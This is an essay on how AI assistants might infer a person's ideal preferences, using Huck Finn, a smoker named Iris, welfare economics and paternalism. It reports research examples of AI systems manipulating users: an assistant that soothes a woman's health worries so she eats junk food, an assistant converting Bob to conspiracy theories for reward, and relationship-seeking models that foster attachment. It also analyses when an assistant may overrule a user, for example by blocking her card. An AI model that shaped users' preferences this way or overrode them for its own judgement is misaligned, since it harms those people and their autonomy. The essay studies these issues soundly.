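Choices outperformed instructions most for people whose decisions showed patterns like those described by the economist Maurice Allais. For example, someone might prefer \$30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of \$40, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of \$40 to a 25 per cent chance of \$30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory her ranking should stay the same. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such patterns in each person. Among people with none, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each additional pattern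 lowered the match by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices, perhaps because these people's preferences are harder to describe.

People were also poor at judging which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent picked that agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

None of this shows that an assistant meant to serve a person's ideal preference should learn from her choices. Ellis and Huang count an agent as successful when it does what the person does next. Suppose the cake-eater tells her agent to buy fruit, but on evenings when she chooses for herself, she still takes cake 80 times in 100. By this measure, an agent that ignores her instruction and always picks cake would do much better than one that follows it, matching her choices 80 per cent of the time rather than 20 per cent.

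The same question could arise with the lotteries. A person who sees the Allais pattern in her own choices might stand by it or call it a mistake. If she calls it a mistake, an agent that reproduced the pattern would be copying her error. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her choices and statements diverge, for example because of present bias.

When the two kinds of evidence given to an AI agent conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference comes from how the two companies train their models. If so, the companies have already trained their models to handle these conflicts in a particular way, whether or not they meant to.

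### Three ratings of the same advice

Later ratings can also conflict with one another. Suppose a chatbot advises Grace to stop seeing her sister for a while, and she does. She rates the advice three times on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 means she would have been just as happy without it.

| When she rates it | Rating | How she feels |
|---|---|---|
| That evening | +4 | Angry, and comforted by the advice |
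| The next morning | −6 | Calmer, and sorry about the quarrel |
| A year later | +3 | Settled, and glad of the distance |

A developer wants to use these ratings to decide whether the chatbot should give such advice again. The decision depends on how the developer combines them:

| Rule | Result | Give the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the latest rating | +3 | Yes |
| Average all three equally | +0.3 | Yes |
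| Average them, but give the last one half weight | −0.2 | No |
| Use the rating from the calm morning | −6 | No |
| Give the advice only if no rating is negative | One is negative | No |

Each rule has something in its favour. A year later, Grace knows the most about how the advice worked out, but she may be rationalising, since it would be painful to admit that she lost a year with her sister for nothing. She would give a 3 if the relationship really was bad for her, but she might also give a 3 to protect herself from regret. The morning rating could be her calm judgement or what she thinks a good sister ought to say.

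The developer could ask Grace which of her ratings to trust, but her answer may depend on when she is asked. In the evening she may well defend the evening rating, and a year later the most recent one. Her answer would be a fourth rating, and the developer would need a reason to trust it over the other three.

Asking Grace for her reasons would help more. If her rating fell overnight because she learned that her sister had been ill, hardly anyone would prefer the evening rating. Her reasons help when new information explains the change, but not when she knows the same facts each time and weighs them differently.

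### When the system has changed the person

A chatbot that Grace has used for a year may also have influenced her view of her sister. If it agreed with her every time she complained, her later rating partly measures how much the chatbot persuaded her.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that show how this can happen. The researchers varied how strongly AI models sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but showed more signs of attachment and became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not discernibly benefit. A developer who waited a month before asking people whether they wanted more would be asking when the temptation was stronger. If the developer instead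 asked how much they enjoyed the conversations, their ratings would be lower than at the start.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating junk food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

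In a second example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. He rates being shown them at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the assistant adds up his ratings as they come in, three rounds give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him gives a positive total by the third round. If it uses only his final view of everything that happened, even the first round counts as +100, so the total is positive from the start. Hindsight makes the problem worse here, because the converted Bob has seen the consequences and approves of them.

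Relying on a person's first preferences has problems too. In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write long after he came to dislike it.

Carroll and colleagues, who use these examples, compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count and find that each allows harmful influence or makes the assistant too cautious. One of the cautious rules lets the assistant act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if it had done nothing, which in Bob's case rules out every action.

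They also argue that it may be impossible to identify the right choice from the mathematics. If Bob's story were about piano lessons he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, but many people would be glad someone had pushed him.

### Judging by the final preference

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how they may do it. This is a proposal on paper, with no experiments so far. One of the limits, which they call reflective endorsement, judges everything that happened by the preferences the person has at the end. If $\tau$ is the whole course of events up to time $T$, and $\theta_T$ is what she wants at that time, the system's behaviour is acceptable only if

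$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

The left side measures how dissatisfied she is, looking back, compared with what could easily have happened instead. The right side is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $T$. Using Grace's ratings as a rough guide, the advice to avoid her sister passes if $T$ is the first evening, fails if it is the next morning and passes again if it is a year later. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and suggest that designers could require endorsement over a longer period instead. Grace would still not endorse the advice on one morning of that period, so someone would have to decide how much that morning counts.

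Converting Bob would also pass the test, so Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence. It caps how far and how fast a person's preferences can diverge from what they would have become under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system. A strict cap would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories but also rule out the piano lessons. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

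The designer therefore has to choose the time, the baseline and the caps. Kanwal and Tran say that alignment is "underdetermined" until someone decides which changes in a person's preferences count as improvements.

Another of their limits, which is easier to accept, is that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs affect what they want. This would stop an assistant from converting Bob with false claims, even if he was grateful afterwards. It might not stop the chatbot from advising Grace to avoid her sister, because the chatbot could do that without telling her anything false.

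## The smoker, Huckleberry Finn and what makes a preference ideal

To choose among Grace's three ratings, a designer needs an account of what makes one preference better founded than another. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, and two cases test them well because they support opposite conclusions.

Iris smokes ten cigarettes a day and wishes she didn't. She knows the risks, has thought about them many times and tells her doctor that she wants to quit. After dinner she lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. Most people would say that her judgement rather than her smoking shows her ideal preference.

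Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's 1884 novel, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up in Missouri among people who took slavery for granted, so he believes that helping Jim means robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He decides to report Jim and paddles towards the shore. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting for runaways then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out. He says "He's white" and blames himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

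A system that always treated people's considered judgement as their ideal preference, and acting against it as weakness, would help Iris quit smoking, but it would also help Huck hand Jim over. If it instead always treated what people do as their ideal preference, it would protect Jim but keep supplying Iris with cigarettes.

Jim has a claim to his freedom whatever Huck wants, so no assistant should help return him to slavery, even if that were Huck's deepest wish. As a test of ideal preference, the case raises the narrower question of whether Huck's judgement or his act better reflects what he himself cares about.

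### When the act is wiser than the judgement

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's reasons favor reporting Jim. Miss Watson has never harmed Huck, and he knows that Jim is running away. Huck has only a feeling against reporting him. When Jim thanks him, Huck feels sick, but he doesn't think of a new argument.

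Bennett thinks principles should sometimes override feelings. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should hand the child over, however much she pities it. Principles are useful because they help people act well when they are angry, depressed or mean. But people should also check their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when his experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. Huck never considers revising his principles. He assumes that the morality he learned is the only one there is, and decides to give up on morality altogether.

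This makes it harder to learn a person's ideal preference by asking her. As Bennett points out, nobody can coherently say that a principle she accepts is bad. She can admit that some of her principles are probably wrong, but she can't say which.

Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In *Moral Worth*, she uses the term *inverse akrasia* for doing the right thing against one's best judgement. On her reading, Huck's time on the raft has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself. They share a language and superstitions, and Huck even finds himself apologising to Jim. He never puts this into words, but it is a large part of why he can't betray Jim. So he acts for the reason that makes the act right, without knowing it. Arpaly compares him to a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping his classmates.

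Inverse akrasia also occurs outside morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Arpaly's example of Emily, who has always thought that she should finish a PhD in chemistry. But she is restless, sad and unmotivated, and her talents lie elsewhere. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts all this and decides to carry on. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement and does what she has most reason to do. Arpaly argues that a best judgement is "just another belief", which may fit badly with everything else a person believes and wants. In a passage quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she adds that following such a judgement can be seriously irrational when ignoring it would be only trivially irrational.

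Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasons badly, because she ignores her own conclusion about what to do. They may be right, but they are criticizing how she reached her decision. To help Emily, an assistant needs to know whether leaving is good for her.

If the judgement is only one belief among many, a learner needs another way to tell Huck's sympathy from Iris's craving. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 1999) argues that an act reflects on a person to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are deep and don't conflict with other deep ones. The paper is about praise and blame, but the idea carries over to preferences. Huck's refusal fits with his promise to keep Jim's secret, his apology and their weeks of friendship. Iris's craving conflicts with her plans for her health, and she doesn't defend it.

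The test gives the expected answer in both cases, but only because of their details. If Iris met her closest friends on smoking breaks and thought of herself as someone who enjoys life's risks, her smoking would fit in fairly well. Huck's respect for property is also deeply held. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that people who judge others by the quality of their will should stop talking about "real selves".

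Philosophers also disagree about how much praise Huck deserves for helping Jim. James Montmarquet argues that Huck deserves none, because he doesn't believe that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects the view that he deserves no praise.

In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck acts against his judgement. When Twain read the episode to audiences in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". On this reading, Huck has no settled judgement when he lies to the men. His conscience is a poor guide to what he believes, since he expects it would have tormented him just as much if he had given Jim up. It could torment him for that only if he already felt, at some level, that betraying Jim was wrong.

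Holton accepts that people often do the right thing against a mistaken judgement, but he thinks they rarely do it for the right moral reason without realising it. People like to think well of themselves, so they tend to notice their good motives, and sympathy usually changes what they believe as well as what they do. Arpaly has answered that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. Holton's point would still be useful to a system learning human values. If he is right, someone like Huck will usually show signs of doubt, so the system would learn more by asking how sure he is of his judgement than by recording only the judgement.

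### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The best-known defence of Iris's judgement starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who both wants the drug and wants not to take it. He also wants the second desire to move him, and Frankfurt calls this wish a *second-order volition*. If he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him (quoted in notes from Pomona College). A "wanton" has the same two desires about the drug but doesn't care which one moves him.

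Iris is like the unwilling addict, so on this view her ideal preference is to quit. This conclusion doesn't assume that health matters more than pleasure. Another smoker might be glad that her craving moves her, and an assistant should treat her differently from Iris. To tell the two apart, a learner would have to ask "Do you want this craving to decide what you do?" as well as "Do you want a cigarette?"

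A learner should be careful about inferring how much Iris wants to quit smoking from whether she succeeds. The philosopher Edmund Henden points out that many addicts make an effort that would be enough for someone without an addiction. If Iris has relapsed five times, that is stronger evidence of how hard quitting is than of how much she wants to.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is only another desire. If Iris's wish for a cigarette doesn't gain authority merely because she has it, it isn't clear why her wish about that wish should. Adding a third level doesn't help, because the same question arises there. Watson thinks authority comes from what a person values. People deciding what to do usually ask what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on. They can also want something without thinking it worth doing at all.

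Watson's account also supports Iris's judgement, and for a better reason. But neither account works for Huck. He wants his conscience to win and is ashamed when it doesn't, and if asked what was worth doing, he would probably say reporting Jim. Upbringing can shape what people value as thoroughly as tobacco shapes what they crave. Frankfurt and Watson could fairly reply that they were explaining free action, not what is good for anyone. A designer who uses their accounts to define an ideal preference is using them for a different purpose.

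### What a better-informed self would want

Other philosophers give authority to the preferences a person would have with more information. Richard Brandt (1979) calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton (1986) asks what a fully informed version of the person would want her to want in her actual position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

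The two tests can disagree about Iris. If her craving survived every vivid image of a diseased lung, it would be rational by Brandt's test. Railton's adviser can take the craving into account without sharing it. The adviser might want Iris to try nicotine patches, knowing that Iris has failed each time she tried to stop abruptly.

Full information seems to give the right result for Huck. If he fully understood what slavery did to Jim and had heard the arguments against it, he would probably drop the belief that makes him feel guilty. But this relies on the sympathy he already has. Bennett describes the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who held that the saints in heaven would watch the torments of the damned and not be sorry for them. These saints know exactly how much the damned are suffering. Someone who felt as they do could learn every fact about slavery and still send Jim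 back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extends this approach to a powerful AI acting for all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would act where these wishes agree and mostly hold back where they conflict. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves his extrapolated wish.

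Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky names three things that could go wrong with a prediction. *Spread* is how uncertain it is, *muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. For Iris the distance is very short, since she already agrees she should quit. Huck would need a good deal of education before he saw that he had been right to lie. Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for this kind of moral growth, partly so that an AI would not make the values of its time permanent. We can only guess whether the wishes of everyone in Huck's Missouri would have converged on freeing Jim, since some educated people defended slavery at length.

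David Sobel (1994) argues that the fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare two lives properly, she has to know what each is like to live. In one of Iris's possible futures, Iris hasn't thought about cigarettes for thirty years. An adviser who vividly remembers a lifetime of craving can't experience that future as Iris would. If she forgets each life before trying the next, she never remembers them all together. Sobel also suggests that the adviser might see Iris's ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, in which case she would be a poor judge of how it should go.

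Connie Rosati (1995) asks why Iris should listen to this adviser. Someone who had absorbed that much information would have a different personality and different concerns, so Iris could reasonably see her as a stranger. An adviser who was only slightly better informed would be easier to trust but would have less to add.

David Enoch (2005) asks why anyone who thinks that preferences determine what is good should idealise them. We prefer an accurate thermometer because there is a temperature to measure correctly. If nothing is good for Iris apart from what she wants, her informed wishes can't be more accurate than her uninformed ones. Sobel replies that information makes a wish apply to the real option instead of an imagined one. Lonnie wants a drink that will make him feel better, and milk won't. This seems right about facts, but it doesn't justify the other conditions that people usually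 add, such as calm. Iris already has the facts while she is smoking. Requiring her to be calm as well assumes that a craving distorts her view of a cigarette, and this will be disputed by anyone who thinks that only a smoker with a craving knows how good a cigarette is.

A learner can't observe anyone's fully informed self, so it would have to extrapolate from small steps. It could predict how Iris's view will change when she learns what five more years of smoking would do to her lungs, then tell her and check the prediction. Former smokers' opinions of quitting are evidence too, though they come mostly from people who succeeded. A run of correct predictions about small steps would give some support to a prediction about a slightly larger one, but very little to a prediction about what Iris would want if she knew everything.

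### Keeping choices and discarding bad conditions

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), both economists, try to avoid hypothetical selves. They describe a choice by the set of available options $X$ and the *ancillary conditions* $d$, which are features of the situation that affect the choice but not what the options are, such as the time of day. If $C(X,d)$ is what the person chooses, then she unambiguously prefers $x$ to $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, when

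$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every retained } (X,d) \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

In words, she never chooses $y$ when she could have had $x$. Suppose Iris orders no cigarettes when she shops on Sunday but takes one whenever a friend offers it after dinner. If we keep both kinds of choice, neither option ranks above the other. Not smoking ranks higher if we discard the after-dinner choices, and smoking ranks higher if we discard the Sunday ones.

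Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard a choice if there is evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as from psychology or neuroscience, that the person misunderstood her options. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that cues such as the smell of smoke can trigger drug use that the user would regard as a mistake. If that is what happens after dinner, the ranking favours quitting. A learner would have to estimate how well Iris understands her options in each setting, and tests of her attention, memory and expectations could help.

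The method is risky when applied to Huck. He saves Jim by lying to the men while hurried, frightened and upset, which are all common grounds for distrusting a choice. Discarding that choice would leave only his decision to report Jim. Bernheim and Rangel's own test is narrower and probably wouldn't discard either choice, because Huck knows the relevant facts both times. It would then give no ranking, which is still better than a wrong one.

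*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that neither this approach nor the previous one is sufficient on its own, because a person's preferences don't determine what counts as "full information" or which conditions are "ancillary". Deciding either requires a view about human flourishing or authenticity.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) go further and deny that there is always a true preference to recover. Their example is Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. DesRoches sets out the dispute in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supposed that Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, and so truly prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity,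 and that what he notices depends on whether he is looking at the cake or at his waist in the mirror. To call his preference in either setting mistaken, we would have to imagine a perfectly rational agent inside him whose preferences don't depend on what he happens to notice. They add that even if Joe could reason without limit, the way the food was displayed might still sway him, because logic doesn't determine how much cake he should give up for his health.

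This is a good argument about Joe, who has a different opinion in each place. It is less convincing about Iris, who thinks she should quit even while she is smoking, so a change of setting doesn't explain her conflict. Hausman has also replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without assuming that people have a complete set of underlying rational preferences.

DesRoches looks for something more stable than a preference. If Joe has a *value commitment* to his health, he feels strongly about it, thinks he has good reasons for it and holds to it across many situations. A choice that fits a plan based on this commitment expresses what DesRoches calls a values-based preference. Iris may well have such a commitment. A learner could look for one by checking whether she gives reasons for quitting and whether those reasons stay the same from week to week. Neither of Huck's motives clearly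 qualifies as a value commitment. His loyalty to Jim is strong and lasting, but he can't justify it. He does have a justification for reporting Jim, but he wavers as soon as Jim speaks to him.

Sugden proposes that we stop looking for true preferences and instead give people more opportunity. He imagines a person who takes responsibility for all her choices, past and future, and wants to be able to get whatever she turns out to want. An assistant that followed this proposal would need to estimate very little about Iris. It would find her both cigarettes and nicotine patches at good prices and leave the choice to her.

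Iris might be better off with fewer opportunities, though, and might say so. Sugden doubts that many people really want to restrict themselves. The evidence is mixed. Gym-goers accepted contracts that made no sense for them, but most phone users set limits they could have removed. If Iris asks for a shop that won't sell to her, a defender of opportunity can count that shop as another option she should have. That is a sensible answer, but it gives her Sunday self some power over her after-dinner self, which the approach was meant to avoid.

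### Standards that suit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences as they go, from their values and reasons, so these preferences vary with context and change over time. Some values may also lack a common scale on which to trade them off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

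Fiduciary law suggests how this might work. According to Benthall and Shekman, duties of loyalty and care apply where a client can't specify in a contract everything an adviser should do. Courts and legislators work out what these duties require in each profession. A trustee in the United States, for instance, has to invest prudently by the standards of modern portfolio theory, which replaces a guess about each beneficiary's tastes with an expert standard.

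Under one possible standard, Iris's assistant would remind her once of her plan to quit, never offer her cigarettes unprompted, and order them if she still asks. The assistant could follow this standard without knowing which of her preferences was ideal. It would need to know what Iris and people like her would accept from an assistant, and the evidence for that would come from public deliberation and complaints, as well as from Iris.

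In Huck's case, the result depends on who negotiates the standard. Missouri's slaveholders would have required an assistant to report runaways. If Jim also had a say, as the proposal requires, he would not have agreed to that. This is the only account here that protects Jim for his own sake, whatever Huck wants.

But the standards have to address what serves a person's interests, which brings back the original problem. Investment managers can use portfolio theory, but nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how Iris should spend her evenings.

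Edelman and colleagues propose that systems should represent why people want things, using what they call thick models of value. In a list of preferences, the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks arbitrary. A model that also included people's reasons could represent it as progress. Such a model might record that Iris values ten quiet minutes outdoors with her sister, and the assistant could then suggest that they take the break without cigarettes. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

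The accounts ask a learner for different things:

| Account | What a learner has to estimate | Evidence that could help | Iris | Huck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Which desire she wants to act on, or what she thinks worth doing | Her answers during a craving and at other times | Quit | Report Jim |
| Whole self | How deep a wish runs, and how well it fits with the others | Conduct in many settings over a long time | Probably quit | Protect Jim |
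| Full information | What she would want if she knew much more | How her view changes as she learns a little more | Probably quit | Probably protect Jim |
| Choices under good conditions | Where she misunderstands her options | Tests of attention, memory and expectations | Quit, if cues mislead her | No ranking |
| Opportunity | Which options she might want | Prices and availability | Leave it to her | Leave it to him |
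| Role standards | What those affected would accept | Deliberation that includes them | Depends on the standard | Protect Jim, if he has a say |

A learner cannot work out which row to use from a record of behaviour alone, as the theorem about planners and rewards implies. But a designer does not always have to choose. Four of the six accounts probably favour quitting for Iris, and the other two allow an assistant to help her quit. The six accounts disagree about Huck, and an assistant that noticed this would have good reason not to hold him to his judgement.

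### When an assistant may overrule someone

Suppose an assistant has good evidence that Iris would ideally prefer to quit smoking, but after dinner she tells it to order cigarettes. Overriding this instruction to follow her ideal preference would be *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's choice for their own good.

John Stuart Mill allowed one exception to his opposition to paternalism. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he may cross if he likes. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into *soft paternalism*, which permits interference only when a choice isn't really voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. An assistant could correct a false belief about cigarettes on these grounds. Iris has no such false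 belief, so the assistant would have to claim that her craving makes her choice less than voluntary. But akrasia, unlike compulsion, is by definition something a person could have resisted.

How sure the assistant should be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that an action benefits Iris by $b$ if she would ideally prefer to quit and costs her $c$ if she wouldn't. It is worth taking when the probability that she would prefer to quit is above $c/(b+c)$. With some invented numbers:

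| Action | Benefit if she would rather quit | Cost if she would rather smoke | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention her plan to quit | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Delay the order by an hour | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Refuse to place the order | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Block her card so that she can't buy any | 6 | 24 | 80% |

This calculation leaves out the possibility that being overruled is bad for Iris even if she would rather quit. If having a machine block her card harms her by 7, the benefit of 6 becomes a loss of 1, and no amount of confidence that she would rather quit justifies blocking it. People who think adults have a right to make their own mistakes would object to the calculation itself, at least for the last row.

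Iris could change the situation by consenting in advance. A *Ulysses contract* is an instruction to ignore one's own later instructions. It is named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. For example, Iris might tell her assistant on Sunday not to order cigarettes that week, even if she begs. If it refuses her on Tuesday, it is following an instruction she gave because she expected to make that request.

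Psychiatric patients sometimes make similar arrangements. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder about directives that ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Of the 565 people who explained their views, 82 per cent were in favour, and the main reason they gave was that illness distorted their thinking.

Consent in advance counts for a lot when, as here, the person agrees with it before and after and describes the time in between as a distortion, but it may not be decisive. Ostapiuk recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which Captain Ahab's crew hold him down and burn the stump of his leg to save his life while he begs them to stop. Schelling first treats the case as easy, then doubts that it is. Even if Ahab had asked for the operation beforehand and was grateful afterwards, he would not have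 been in that pain before or after, so he could not say at either time whether the agony was worth it to the man who felt it.

Ostapiuk thinks people should follow their intentions, which come from reason, rather than the desires of the moment. That works well for Iris, but it implies that Huck should have reported Jim, because that was what he intended to do.

Sometimes the later self has changed its mind rather than given in to temptation. Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he asks. Whether she should keep her promise depends on why he changed his mind, which she can't learn from the document. She probably should if he has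 become selfish, but probably shouldn't if he has learned that the gift would ruin the peasants.

An assistant would also need to know how Iris came to consent. Benthall and Shekman warn that a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to present choices so that people agree without understanding what they are agreeing to. A contract obtained that way would bind her to what the company wanted. It would be safer for the assistant to accept only contracts that she proposes, let them expire, and let her cancel with a day's notice. The delay would outlast most cravings but still let her change her mind. Refusing to buy her cigarettes is also easier to justify than blocking her card, because she can still walk to the shop and buy them herself.

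Huck could have made a Ulysses contract at two different times. When he first met Jim on the run, he promised not to tell, even if people despised him for it. Later, when he decided to report Jim, he felt "light as a feather" and might gladly have asked someone to hold him to that decision. Both commitments would have been sincere, and both would have anticipated a real temptation to back out. An assistant bound by the first would have protected Jim, while one bound by the second would have handed him over.
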